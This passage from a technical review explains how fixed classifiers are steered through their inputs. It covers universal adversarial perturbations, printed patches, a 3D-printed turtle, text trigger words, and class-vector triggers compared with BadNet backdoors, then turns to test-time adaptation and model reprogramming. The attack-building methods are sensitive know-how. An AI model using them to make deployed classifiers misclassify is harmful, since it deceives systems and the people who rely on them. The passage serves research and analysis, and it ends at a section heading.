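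Lei and colleagues also prove that the leading direction is the best one under a simplified model of the loss. But in the proof, each input can move a different distance along that direction, or even backwards, whereas a shared pattern moves every input by the same amount.

### How many inputs the search needs

A search can fit a pattern to peculiarities of its sample. Lei and colleagues bound the difference between a pattern's average loss on a sample and its average loss over all inputs. If losses are capped at 9, the difference is at most 0.60 for 500 inputs and 0.13 for 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. But the bound applies only to a pattern chosen without looking at the sample. The search selects a pattern because it does well on the sample, so its success can be measured fairly only on inputs left out of the search.

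With 10,000 ImageNet images, this overfitting is slight. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' pattern for GoogLeNet changed the output for 80.8 per cent of images in the sample and 78.9 per cent of new images. With 500 images, at least half the classes have no example in the sample, and the results can be much worse.

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods at both sample sizes with a budget of 10. The table gives the percentage of 50,000 new images for which patterns made on ResNet-152 changed the output. "Others" is the average for AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

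| Method | 500 images: ResNet-152 | 500 images: others | 10,000 images: ResNet-152 | 10,000 images: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up single-image changes | 18.0 | 23.6 | 57.4 | 42.0 |
| Gradient steps | 18.9 | 25.7 | 90.3 | 63.2 |
| Gradient steps combining small batches (SGA) | 43.0 | 43.3 | 92.9 | 67.6 |
| Gradient steps on harder images (AT-UAP) | 80.5 | 57.8 | 92.1 | 64.7 |
| Gradient steps on harder images and networks (DM-UAP) | 83.9 | 66.0 | 92.9 | 68.5 |

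Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 84.0 per cent for the first method on ResNet-152 with 10,000 images, compared with 57.4 per cent here. The difference may come from how long each group ran the search.

The last two methods make the task harder during the search. AT-UAP first alters each image slightly so that the network classifies it more confidently, then updates the pattern to overcome that change. DM-UAP, by Zhang and colleagues, also adjusts the weights of a temporary copy of the network to lower the loss, while the classifier being steered stays fixed. A pattern that works against many such variants is less likely to depend on details of a few images or of one network.

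This protection helps most when images are scarce. On ResNet-152, DM-UAP beat plain gradient steps by 65 points with 500 images, but by fewer than 3 with 10,000. On VGG-16, it took 2 hours 21 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for gradient steps.

The sample size needed to avoid overfitting varies. On AlexNet, plain gradient steps changed 89.2 per cent of outputs with 500 images, compared with 96.3 per cent with 10,000. Shafahi and colleagues found that results on Inception-v3 improved sharply once the sample had more images than there were classes (1,000 for ImageNet). *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, puts the number of images needed to change at least half of outputs at around 2,000. Zhang and colleagues found that gains level off beyond a certain sample size.

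Gradient steps are therefore the natural choice with white-box access and thousands of inputs. DM-UAP is worth the extra computation when only a few hundred inputs are available or the pattern must transfer. The leading direction is suitable when there are only a few dozen unlabelled images. Adding up single-image changes now has little advantage, except that it can reuse an existing single-image search and stop at a chosen success rate.

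Evolutionary search can find a universal pattern without gradients. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, keep a population of candidates, combine the more successful ones and alter some values at random. They score each candidate by the share of images it makes the network misclassify, minus a penalty for excessive size, and switch image batches from time to time to limit overfitting. After 64 rounds, accuracy had fallen from 69.8 to 40.6 per cent on GoogLeNet, from 76.1 to 30.9 on ResNet-50 and from 81.1 to 58.2 on ViT-B/16, a transformer.

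### Patches and printed patterns

For a patch, let m be a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The classifier receives

(1 − m) × image + m × patch

The search follows the average gradient as before but updates only the values inside the mask. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used this approach to make a printed sticker that led a classifier to label a banana a toaster. Patches are still used as test cases. *SpaNN* (2025), which studies how to detect them, includes a shared 50-by-50-pixel patch designed to make a classifier output "electric guitar".

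For a printed patch, the search usually averages the loss over positions, sizes, angles and lighting as well as over images. At each step, it draws some images, transforms the patch at random, places it in each image and computes the loss. It then backpropagates through the transformation to update the original patch.

For example, suppose a linear classifier has the weights (3, −1, 3, −1), the score must rise by 0.3 to change the output, and each input value can change by at most 0.1. The strongest pattern is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which raises the score by 0.8. But if the camera shifts the pattern by one place, with the last value moving to the front, the same pattern lowers the score by 0.8. The flat pattern (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) raises the score by only 0.4, but this is enough to change the output, and it happens in both positions. The average rise over the two positions is 0 for the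 first pattern and 0.4 for the flat one, so the search selects the flat one.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to a solid object in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They optimised the surface of a 3D-printed turtle over simulated viewpoints and lighting so that a classifier would label it a rifle, which it did in 82 of 100 photographs. The inputs were all views of one object, so the result shows that a pattern can still work when photographed, but not that the same surface would work on other objects.

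### Short word sequences

For text, a shared pattern can be a few words placed in front of every input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to shortlist the words. A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, so the gradient can estimate how a replacement would affect the loss:

1. Start with a neutral sequence such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch.
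2. Compute the average gradient of the loss for the target class with respect to the embedding of each trigger word.
3. For each possible replacement, multiply the change in embedding by this gradient. The result estimates the change in loss.
4. Run the classifier on the most promising replacements and keep those that lower the loss most.
5. Repeat for each position and for new batches until the sequence stops improving.

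The estimate in step 3 can be poor because replacing a word is a large change, so step 4 checks the shortlist on the real classifier.

Adding the three words "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. Wallace and colleagues excluded words with an obvious sentiment because these could have changed a review's true class. For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, triggers cut accuracy from 89.94 to 0.55 per cent on pairs where it does. The triggers also transferred to other models on every task the researchers tested.

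### Aiming at a class's internal representation

The methods above optimise a pattern using the classifier's output or how strongly the pattern disturbs a layer. A trigger can also be optimised to produce a particular internal state. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (Kim and Do, 2025) defines a Class Vector using a network's representation, the list of numbers it computes just before its final classification step. A Class Vector is the average representation of a class after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, minus its average before.

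To move images from class 1 to class 2, they set the target

average representation of class 1 + λ × (Class Vector 2 − Class Vector 1)

and adjust the trigger's pixels until images of class 1 that carry it have representations close to the target. The weights stay fixed. Before fine-tuning, the average representations of the classes almost coincide, so with λ = 1 the target is close to the ordinary average for class 2. A larger λ aims beyond it.

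Kim and Do tested two kinds of trigger on traffic signs, satellite images and house numbers. The first was a 20 by 20 pixel patch covering 0.8 per cent of the image, with λ = 1.5. The second was faint noise over the whole image, with λ = 1. They used 30, 10 and 200 images respectively to search for the triggers, and measured success on the remaining test images. The table gives average percentages for ViT-B/32, a transformer.

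| Method | Patch success | Noise success | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class Vector trigger | 99.8 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Trigger aimed directly at class 2 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 95.2 |
| Trigger aimed in a random direction | 0.1 | 39.4 | 95.2 |
| BadNet, which changes the weights | 100 | 100 | 10.0 (patch), 9.3 (noise) |

The first three methods don't change the weights, so accuracy on ordinary images stays at 95.2 per cent. BadNet retrains the network to output class 2 when the trigger is present. Its poor accuracy on ordinary images suggests that the retrained network output class 2 for almost everything, which would also explain its perfect success rate. A working backdoor doesn't change the outputs on ordinary images, so BadNet is a weak baseline, and the comparison does not show that changing the weights necessarily ruins a classifier's accuracy.

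The more informative comparison is with a trigger aimed directly at class 2. On ViT-B/32, the Class Vector trigger beat it by only two or three points. The advantage was larger for patches on the bigger ViT-L/14 network, where the Class Vector trigger succeeded every time and the direct one succeeded 69.3 per cent of the time, with wide variation between tasks.

The size of the noise is unclear because Kim and Do mix it into the image at a strength of 0.0002 but state no limit on the noise values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise value would have to differ from the pixel's value by about 20 to change the pixel by one brightness level. Kim and Do also propose that an attacker could make a trigger on a public model with the same design as the target, but they report no success rates for triggers made on one network and used on another.

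## Changing inputs to make the classifier more accurate

A search that pushes a classifier away from the right answer can also make it more accurate, by minimising the loss on the correct class instead of maximising it. This is useful when someone controls an object but not the photographs taken of it. Salman and colleagues give the example of a drone operator, who can repaint a landing pad but cannot control the weather or the angle of approach. Someone who could edit every pixel of the final image would not need the search, because anyone who knows the correct class could write it into the picture.

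### Objects designed to be recognised

Salman and colleagues use two methods to make inputs easier to classify, and call the results unadversarial examples. To make a patch, they run the usual patch search on photographs that already belong to the target class. To make a surface texture, they need a 3D model of the object instead of labelled photographs. They render the object in random poses over random backgrounds and adjust the texture using an approximate gradient passed back through the renderer.

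A patch covering 5 per cent of the image raised accuracy on ImageNet by 26.3 per cent. If the network was the ResNet-50 that the paper names, this must be a relative gain, because ResNet-50 already classifies about 76 per cent of the images correctly. On ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs damaged in 15 ways such as noise, blur and fog, a patch of the same size added 31.7 percentage points to accuracy on average, although the search for the patch had not used any of these kinds of damage.

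Each class has its own patch and the tester chooses the patch using the true label, so these figures partly measure how well a patch can signal a class. A "tiger" patch on a bus might well produce "tiger". The optimised patches signalled the class better than QR codes read by ordinary software, which were much less reliable on the damaged images, and better than fixed random patterns, even with a classifier trained to use those patterns.

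The textures also helped in a simulated city, where a ResNet-18 classified images of a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a lorry taken from 1,000 camera positions at each of five places. Recognition improved for all four objects, in clear and bad weather. Painting the warplane white made recognition worse, so the benefit did not come from brightness alone.

Salman and colleagues printed patches on an inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed each object in 18 poses, with and without its patch. The table shows how many photographs a ResNet-18 classified correctly, calculated from their percentages.

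| Object | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 4 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Eggnog container | 4 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Toy warplane | 12 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

The number of correctly classified photographs rose from 27 to 48 out of 72, but the car accounts for more than half the gain. With one object per class and one photograph per pose, improvements of only three photographs could be due to chance.

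*Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* (2021) applies the same idea to 3D objects and describes helping a classifier as harder than attacking it. One reason may be that an untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the classifier picks any of 999 wrong classes, while assistance must produce the one correct class.

### Substitutes for the right answer

The designer of a sticker knows what the object is, but someone classifying new photographs does not, and so cannot compute the loss on the correct class. Test-time adaptation means adjusting a classifier or its inputs using unlabelled test data, usually because that data differs from the training data. It requires a substitute for the label, and three are common.

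The most popular is low entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the class probabilities are:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₘ log pₘ)

Lowering the entropy of a classifier's output probabilities makes it more confident. For example, probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent have an entropy of 0.83, while 98, 1 and 1 per cent have an entropy of 0.11. The hope is that confident outputs are more often correct.

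Another substitute is agreement across altered copies of an image, such as different crops. Suppose a two-class classifier gives one copy probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and another copy 10 and 90. Each output has an entropy of 0.33, but their average, 50 and 50, has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy of the average is low only when the classifier confidently assigns the copies to the same class.

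Another method is to match feature statistics. It records the mean and standard deviation of the network's internal values on ordinary images, then searches for a change to the test images that brings their internal values back towards those statistics. This requires access to the network's internal values and to either suitable images or their recorded statistics.

### A search that only runs the network forwards

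Wang and Wang (2026), in *FOZO*, combine low entropy with matching feature statistics. Their method needs no backpropagation, only forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on an input. It works on a transformer that cuts an image into squares and converts each square into a list of numbers called a token. FOZO adds three learned tokens, 2,304 numbers in all, and adjusts them as follows:

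1. Take the next batch of 64 unlabelled images and draw a random direction Z for the added tokens P.
2. Run the batch twice, once with P + εZ and once with P − εZ, where ε is a small step.
3. For each run, compute the entropy of the outputs plus 0.4 times the mismatch in feature statistics.
4. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2ε. This gives the slope along Z.
5. Move P along Z in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope.
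6. Return the predictions from the better run.
7. Shrink ε by 10 per cent for the next batch, down to a minimum. If the loss has jumped above its recent average, reset ε to its starting value.

Steps 2 to 4 are the slope measurement of NES, so each extra random direction costs two more passes.

On heavily damaged ImageNet-C images, FOZO raised accuracy from 55.57 to 59.52 per cent with two passes per image and to 62.67 per cent with 28. The test took 94 seconds with the unmodified network, 179 with two passes and 2,351 with 28, so going from two passes to 28 added about three points of accuracy but took about 13 times as long. In a separate test of the components, entropy alone raised accuracy from 55.1 to 57.3 per cent. Adding the feature statistics raised it to 60.1, and adjusting ε as well raised it to 62.7.

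The reference statistics came from the ImageNet validation set, which contains the undamaged originals of the ImageNet-C pictures. This overlap probably helps little, since the method uses only averages from the set, but a user with new photographs would not have clean versions of them.

*DynaPrompt* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the text input of CLIP so that its predictions agree across altered copies of an image. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". DynaPrompt makes 63 random crops of each image and keeps the 10 per cent of the 64 pictures, including the original, that CLIP classifies most confidently. It then adjusts the numbers that represent the words "a photo of a" to lower the entropy of the average prediction for those pictures, and keeps up to ten adjusted versions for later images. Average accuracy on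 four variants of ImageNet rose from 57.20 to 61.81 per cent, at about 0.39 seconds per image. An older method that starts afresh for every image had already reached 60.81 per cent, so the stored versions added one percentage point.

### Which of these methods change the input

*Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes visual prompting, which changes pixels, from visual prompt tuning, which inserts learned tokens into the network. Only visual prompting is steering in the strict sense, because its result is still an image. One can save that image, measure the change with a norm, and submit it to a classifier through black-box access.

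Learned tokens are added after the network's first operation has turned the image into tokens. A transformer that cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 by 16 squares always gets 196 image tokens, so changing the pixels cannot add more. Adding learned tokens requires access to the inside of the network and in effect gives it extra adjustable values, even though the original weights stay fixed.

DynaPrompt leaves the image unchanged and changes the text side of CLIP. Typing a different phrase would change the input to CLIP as a whole, but the numbers DynaPrompt learns need not correspond to any words. The text representations also serve as the final layer of the image classifier, so changing them produces a different classifier.

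The gains of FOZO and DynaPrompt therefore do not show how much changing pixels can improve accuracy without labels. Research on that question dates back to at least 2023, when Gan and colleagues updated pixel prompts during testing, according to *Enhancing Visual Prompting through Expanded Transformation Space and Overfitting Mitigation* (2025). More recent results with black-box access are discouraging. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tried three gradient-free searches for a shared pixel pattern that lowers entropy. The searches changed average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.5 per cent to between 54.5 and 56.0 per cent.

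BETA reached 62.6 per cent accuracy with one call to the target classifier per image. It optimises a frame 16 pixels wide using gradients from a small local network. The local network's entropy gradient was no use by itself, because its cosine similarity to the target's gradient was about 0.0006. BETA instead lowers the entropy of a mixture of both networks' outputs, skips uncertain images, and penalises frames that change the local network's predictions too much.

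However, BETA's final answer also includes the local network's output, which has a weight of 40 per cent, and that network's parameters change during the test. Mixing the outputs without a frame gave 54.2 per cent accuracy, so the frame matters. But the component tests with BETA's frame all use the mixed output, so they do not show how much the frame improved the target classifier's own accuracy.

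Changing pixels has a clearer benefit when labels are available beforehand. In *Whispering to a Blackbox*, Samandarov, Ismoiljonov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to edit pictures of text before EasyOCR, a frozen text-recognition system, reads them. They ran a partly trained editor with several random seeds, kept about 1,000 edits that improved EasyOCR's output, and trained the editor to reproduce them. They then trained it further by rewarding accurate and confident readings. They needed the true text to select edits and compute rewards, but the trained editor does not need it for new images.

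The learned edits reduced the character error rate, roughly the share of characters that need correcting, from 77.2 to 69.1 per cent, but most of the text remained unreadable. The best of 16 standard image filters, a simple contrast adjustment, reduced the rate to 71.4 per cent, 2.3 points higher than with the learned edits. Samandarov and colleagues describe the edits as limited to 0.1 per pixel, but the procedure applies this limit at each of five steps, so the total change could reach 0.5.

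The table lists the costs. The tests differ, so only the first two rows and the two black-box rows are directly comparable with each other.

| Method | What changes | Result (%) | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOZO | Learned tokens | Accuracy 55.6 to 59.5 | 2 forward passes |
| FOZO, more directions | Learned tokens | Accuracy 55.6 to 62.7 | 28 forward passes |
| DynaPrompt | Text side of CLIP | Accuracy 57.2 to 61.8 | 64 copies of the image, plus backpropagation |
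| Gradient-free pixel search (SPSA) | Pixels | Accuracy 55.5 to 55.1 | 16 calls |
| BETA | Pixels and the final output | Accuracy 55.5 to 62.6 | 1 call, plus a local network |
| Editor for EasyOCR | Pixels | Character errors 77.2 to 69.1 | 5 editor passes and 1 EasyOCR pass, after 60 GPU-hours of training |

### More confident in the wrong answer

Entropy doesn't depend on which class is correct. With two classes, probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent have the same entropy as 10 and 90. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) identifies this symmetry as a basic flaw in the objective. If the classifier initially favours the wrong class, the easiest way to lower entropy is often to make it more confident in that class.

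Take logits of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the second class is correct. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the gradient of the entropy for a logit whose class has probability p:

p × (−H − log p)

Here this gives −0.283, 0.141 and 0.142. Subtracting the gradient from the logits, a step of size 1, has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
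| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | 2.283, 0.859, −0.142 |
| Probability of the first class (wrong) | 66.5% | 75.2% |
| Probability of the second class (right) | 24.5% | 18.1% |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Loss on the right class | 1.41 | 1.71 |

The true loss rises even as the quantity being minimised falls. Real methods change the logits only indirectly, through pixels or tokens, but they follow the same signal.

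Sharing one change across many images makes the problem worse, because each mistake affects the images that follow. Xiao and colleagues showed this with CLIP on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. Resetting the prompt for each image gave an accuracy of 54.77 per cent, while carrying the adjusted prompt forward gave 6.96 per cent. When they used the true labels to skip updates on misclassified images, carrying the prompt forward gave 59.38 per cent, which shows that those updates had caused the drop. Pixel patterns can fail in the same way. On low-contrast images, one of the searches by Zhang and colleagues cut accuracy from 32.6 to 4.1 per cent.

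Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, explain why predictions tend to converge on a single class in such failures. Damage to images makes their internal features more alike, which shifts their predictions towards the same few classes. Lowering entropy then raises each image's top logit the most. They prove that if every image in a batch has the same top class, that class's average probability is at least exp(−average entropy). With an average entropy of 0.1, this probability is above 90 per cent, whatever the images show.

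A useful warning sign is therefore that the average prediction over a batch concentrates on a few classes as entropy falls. This is not conclusive without some idea of the expected mix, since images from a motorway camera may in fact show mostly cars. Another sign is that predictions stop depending on the image. DynaPrompt measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops when the image is cropped, and avoids prompts for which the drop is unusually small. Removing this check lowered its average accuracy from 61.81 to 59.23 per cent.

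Falling entropy does not necessarily mean that accuracy is improving. The usual precaution is to ignore images with high entropy, but this offers only partial protection because confident mistakes still pass the filter. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) also notes that high-entropy images are not always harmful. Even a small labelled sample is a better check, because it can reveal a drop in accuracy while entropy is falling.

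## Making a fixed classifier do a new task

The patterns described so far leave the meaning of each class alone. Reprogramming replaces it, so that a classifier trained on photographs can read digits or detect features in DNA. Unlike most test-time adaptation, it needs labelled examples of the new task. A reprogrammed classifier has three parts:

1. The input transformation turns an item from the new task into an input that the classifier accepts. The input program is its adjustable part.
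2. The fixed classifier processes this input as it would any other.
3. The label mapping translates the result into a class of the new task.

*On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026) studies the case where the classifier returns only its top class. The input transformation then determines which original class each item is assigned, and the mapping can only rename that class. If the classifier labels the digits 3 and 8 both as "ostrich", the mapping cannot separate them.

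### Digits on an ImageNet classifier

An MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels can be placed in the centre of the input to an ImageNet classifier that accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels. The digit covers 784 of the 50,176 positions, which leaves 49,392 per colour channel for the program, or 148,176 values across the three channels. The first ten ImageNet classes stand for the digits 0 to 9.

Elsayed and colleagues write the program as P = tanh(W ⊙ M). W holds the adjustable values, and M is a mask that is 0 under the digit and 1 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and tanh keeps every result between −1 and 1, the range of the classifier's pixel values. The search looks for the W that minimises

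−log p(ImageNet class standing for the digit, given the image plus P) + λ‖W‖²

averaged over the training digits. The second term discourages large values, to reduce overfitting. The search repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled digits and place each in the centre of a blank image.
2. Add the same program P to every image.
3. Run the classifier and compute the loss from the probability of the class that stands for the correct digit.
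4. Backpropagate the loss to W, leaving the classifier's weights as they are.
5. Adjust W to lower the loss.

Optimising the program for Inception v3 took 60,000 steps, each using 400 digits. Applying the finished program to an image takes one addition and a lookup in the list of ten classes.

In 2018, they reprogrammed six ImageNet networks, with these accuracies in per cent on new images:

| Network | Counting squares | MNIST | Scrambled MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
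|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 97.09 | 69.11 |
| Inception v4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 97.15 | 66.83 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 96.83 | 67.19 |
| ResNet v2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 96.91 | 62.10 |
| ResNet v2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 96.78 | 63.01 |
| ResNet v2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 97.17 | 58.58 |

The CIFAR-10 results are only about as good as a typical fully connected network achieves when trained for the task. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether the program lacked the capacity for this task or the search had failed to find a better program.

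The researchers also scrambled the digits' pixels so that the images no longer looked like digits or anything in a photograph. Four of the six networks did better on these than on ordinary digits, so reprogramming does not depend on the new images resembling those the network was trained on. Training on adversarial examples did not protect against it. An Inception v3 network trained this way still reached 97.52 per cent on MNIST, perhaps because such training prepares a network for small changes to its input and a program can be large.

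### Where the program goes

A frame keeps the new image intact but may leave it very small. A CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels fills only 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 input. Later methods often resize the image to 192 by 192 first, so the frame is 16 pixels wide and has 39,936 adjustable values. An overlay instead resizes the image to the full 224 by 224 and adds the pattern on top. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) calls the frame design padding and the overlay design watermarking.

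An input-specific mask varies the strength of the pattern from image to image. This is more flexible, but it requires computing a mask for each image, so the program is no longer one fixed pattern.

With only query access, the search has to estimate the gradient, which takes many calls to the classifier at every step. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* avoids most of these calls by using the remote classifier's outputs once to prepare a local network, then reprogramming that network. The resulting program steers the local network instead of the original classifier.

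### Translating the classes

Label mappings differ in how much of the classifier's output they use:

- A fixed mapping pairs each new class with an original class before the search begins, often at random.
- A frequency-based mapping runs the new images through the classifier, counts which original classes they reach, and pairs classes that often occur together. An iterative version recounts as the program changes.
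- A probabilistic mapping uses all the counts. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, estimate how strongly each original class indicates each new one, and update these estimates during training.
- A learned linear mapping gives every original score a weight for every new class, and gradient descent adjusts the weights along with the program.

Suppose a new task has classes A and B, with 100 images of each, and the classifier assigns them as follows:

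| Original class | Images of A | Images of B |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | 60 | 50 |
| Bee | 30 | 5 |
| Pot | 10 | 45 |

If the classifier returns only its top class, a one-to-one mapping that pairs A with "vase" and B with "pot" gets 105 of the 200 images right. A probabilistic mapping also assigns "bee" to A, because 30 of the 35 images labelled "bee" belong to A, and gets 135 right. No mapping of top classes can do better, because the classifier labels 50 images of B "vase", along with most of A. Separating them requires changing the program or using more of the classifier's output. If the B images labelled "vase" tend to have a higher logit for "pot" than the A images do, a linear mapping can tell them apart.

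*You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) lists results for these mappings on 12 image tasks, all using a ResNet-18 with a frame trained for 200 passes through the data. Average accuracy was 27.2 per cent with a random fixed mapping, 37.2 with a frequency-based one, 40.6 with the iterative version and 45.3 with a probabilistic one. Refining the probabilistic mapping to use the probabilities of several top classes raised its accuracy to 46.7, and a learned linear mapping reached 56.3.

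The random mapping did much better with few classes. It reached 82.4 per cent on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, but only 1.0 per cent on a set of scene images in 397 classes.

One can also assign several original classes to each new class. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues assigned ten to each new class and used the highest of their scores as the new class's score. Training was faster this way than with the average. After training, this version needs only the classifier's top class to make a prediction.

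### Words, surnames and DNA

For text, the program has to replace words instead of adding to them. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) learn a replacement rule. For each position in the new text, the rule uses five neighbouring tokens, which may be words or letters. A table gives each of these tokens a set of scores, one for every token in the classifier's vocabulary. The rule adds up the five sets, turns the sums into probabilities with softmax and draws a replacement.

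Gradients cannot pass through the step that samples a token. With white-box access, the search uses the Gumbel-Softmax method, which gives the classifier a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually sharpens the mixture until one token dominates. If the classifier returns only labels, the search uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. It tries a replacement text, scores it +1 if the label maps to the correct class in the new task and −1 if not, and makes the choices that scored well more likely.

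One of their classifiers sorted questions by the type of answer needed, such as a person or a place. They reprogrammed it to sort surnames by language of origin, using the label "location" to mean Scottish. The program turned "Murphy" into "world live exp city What university All is off", which the classifier labelled "location". The program also put "world" in its output for the Polish name "Maly", so the classifier mislabelled that name as Scottish.

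The table compares reprogrammed classifiers with networks trained directly on each task. The small network has one layer and takes the same five-token window as input as the program does, so it is a rough test of what the program could do without the classifier. Ranges cover the different classifiers tested.

| New task | Small network (%) | Reprogrammed with gradients (%) | Reprogrammed with labels only (%) | Full network (%) |
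|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 languages | 71.5 | 97.0–99.7 | 81.0–93.5 | 99.8–99.9 |
| Questions, 6 kinds | 83.8 | 95.2–97.6 | 68.6–95.0 | 96.7–98.3 |
| Arabic tweets, 2 sentiments | 74.8 | 83.5–88.3 | 73.5–84.0 | 87.3–88.8 |

Reprogramming with gradients always beat the small network, so the fixed classifier must have contributed something. But the program seems to have done much of the classifying itself. It often put "Who" into names that it steered towards "human", which suggests that it had already recognised groups of letters typical of a language. The program was also large. Sorting surnames with the question classifier takes a table of 5 × 66 × 1,205 (about 398,000) scores, learned from 3,632 names.

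Neekhara and colleagues' 2021 method extends the idea to text and DNA by turning them into images. Each token has its own learned square of pixels, and the program lays the squares out in order in a grid. An image of 384 by 384 pixels holds 576 squares of 16 by 16. Shorter sequences can use larger squares. A DNA sequence of 60 letters, for example, fits in an eight-by-eight grid of squares that are each 48 pixels wide.

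An ImageNet transformer that received such pictures detected splice junctions, the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene, with 95.3 per cent accuracy. A recurrent network trained on the DNA reached 93.3 per cent, and a classifier based on counts of short letter sequences reached 72.2. The comparison with counts favours the image classifier, because counts discard the position of each letter and the tiles preserve it. On a second DNA task, the reprogrammed transformer reached 82.6 per cent and the recurrent network 86.8. In classifying news articles by topic, a reprogrammed ResNet-50 reached 89.9 per cent, and a classifier that only counted words reached 90.9.

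They also restricted the transformer's output to the probabilities of three ImageNet classes, and a learned linear mapping from these still sorted encyclopedia articles into 14 topics with 96.3 per cent accuracy. The pictures must have changed the three probabilities very systematically, which is good evidence that a program can control a classifier's outputs precisely.

### A strong result without a trained program

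Most of these studies train the program and judge the system as a whole, so a good result may owe more to the label mapping. Li, Ansari and colleagues tested this with YORO, which trains no program at all:

1. Run each labelled image through the classifier once and record all 1,000 logits.
2. Compute the average logits of each new class, and the covariance of the logits within classes, which describes how they vary together.
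3. Calculate a linear mapping from these statistics.

The formula is that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. For logits z, the score of new class c is

zᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

where μ_c is the class's average, Σ the covariance and π_c the class's share of the training images. The formula favours logits that differ consistently between classes. Suppose two classes differ by 1 on average in one logit and by 0.5 in another, and the logits are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 0.25. Their weights are then 1/4 = 0.25 and 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the second logit counts eight times as much, although its averages are closer together.

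Li, Ansari and colleagues report that YORO beat the best earlier gradient-free mapping by 18.4 to 24.4 per cent and the learned linear mapping by 6.3 to 12.3 per cent. These are percentage points. The earlier systems all had programs trained for 200 passes. In two of the three settings, however, YORO also had the advantage of resized images, while the frame-based systems it was compared with kept each image at its original size. An appendix repeats those tests without resizing:

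| Network and input | Best earlier gradient-free mapping (%) | Learned linear mapping (%) | YORO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, overlay, all resized | 50.7 | 60.8 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-18, frame, only YORO resized | 46.7 | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-18, frame, none resized | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, frame, only YORO resized | 53.8 | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, frame, none resized | 53.8 | 71.9 | 67.4 |

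When the methods are treated equally, YORO beats the gradient-free mappings by 8.0 to 18.4 points. It beats the learned linear mapping only with the overlay, and loses to it by 1.6 and 4.5 points with the frames.

The overlay starts at zero and YORO never changes it, so the classifier receives ordinary resized images. In effect, YORO trains a new linear classifier on the outputs of the old one, which is not steering in the sense used here. The new classifier can also be larger than an input program. For 102 kinds of flower, it has 102,000 weights, compared with 39,936 values in a frame 16 pixels wide.

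YORO's 8.3-point lead over the learned linear mapping is more likely to come from gradient descent finding a worse mapping or overfitting than from any harm in training a program. The learned system could in principle have kept its overlay at zero and found the same linear mapping as YORO.

Li, Ansari and colleagues then trained a program for 20 passes, starting from YORO's mapping. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 points for ResNet-18 with a frame, 1.2 for ResNeXt-101 and 2.8 for the overlay. In most runs with ResNet-18, the version without a trained program did at least as well on validation images, so the procedure kept that version.

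House numbers were the main exception. With the label mapping held constant, training only the program raised accuracy on them from 72.3 to 76.0 per cent in one comparison, from 56.5 to 63.3 in another, and from 60.6 to 83.4 in a third that used the overlay. Because only the input changed in these tests, the gains came from the program. The program also improved accuracy on traffic signs. The images in both tasks differ greatly from the photographs in ImageNet, so the original outputs may contain too little information for a linear mapping to use.

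### The same test on CLIP

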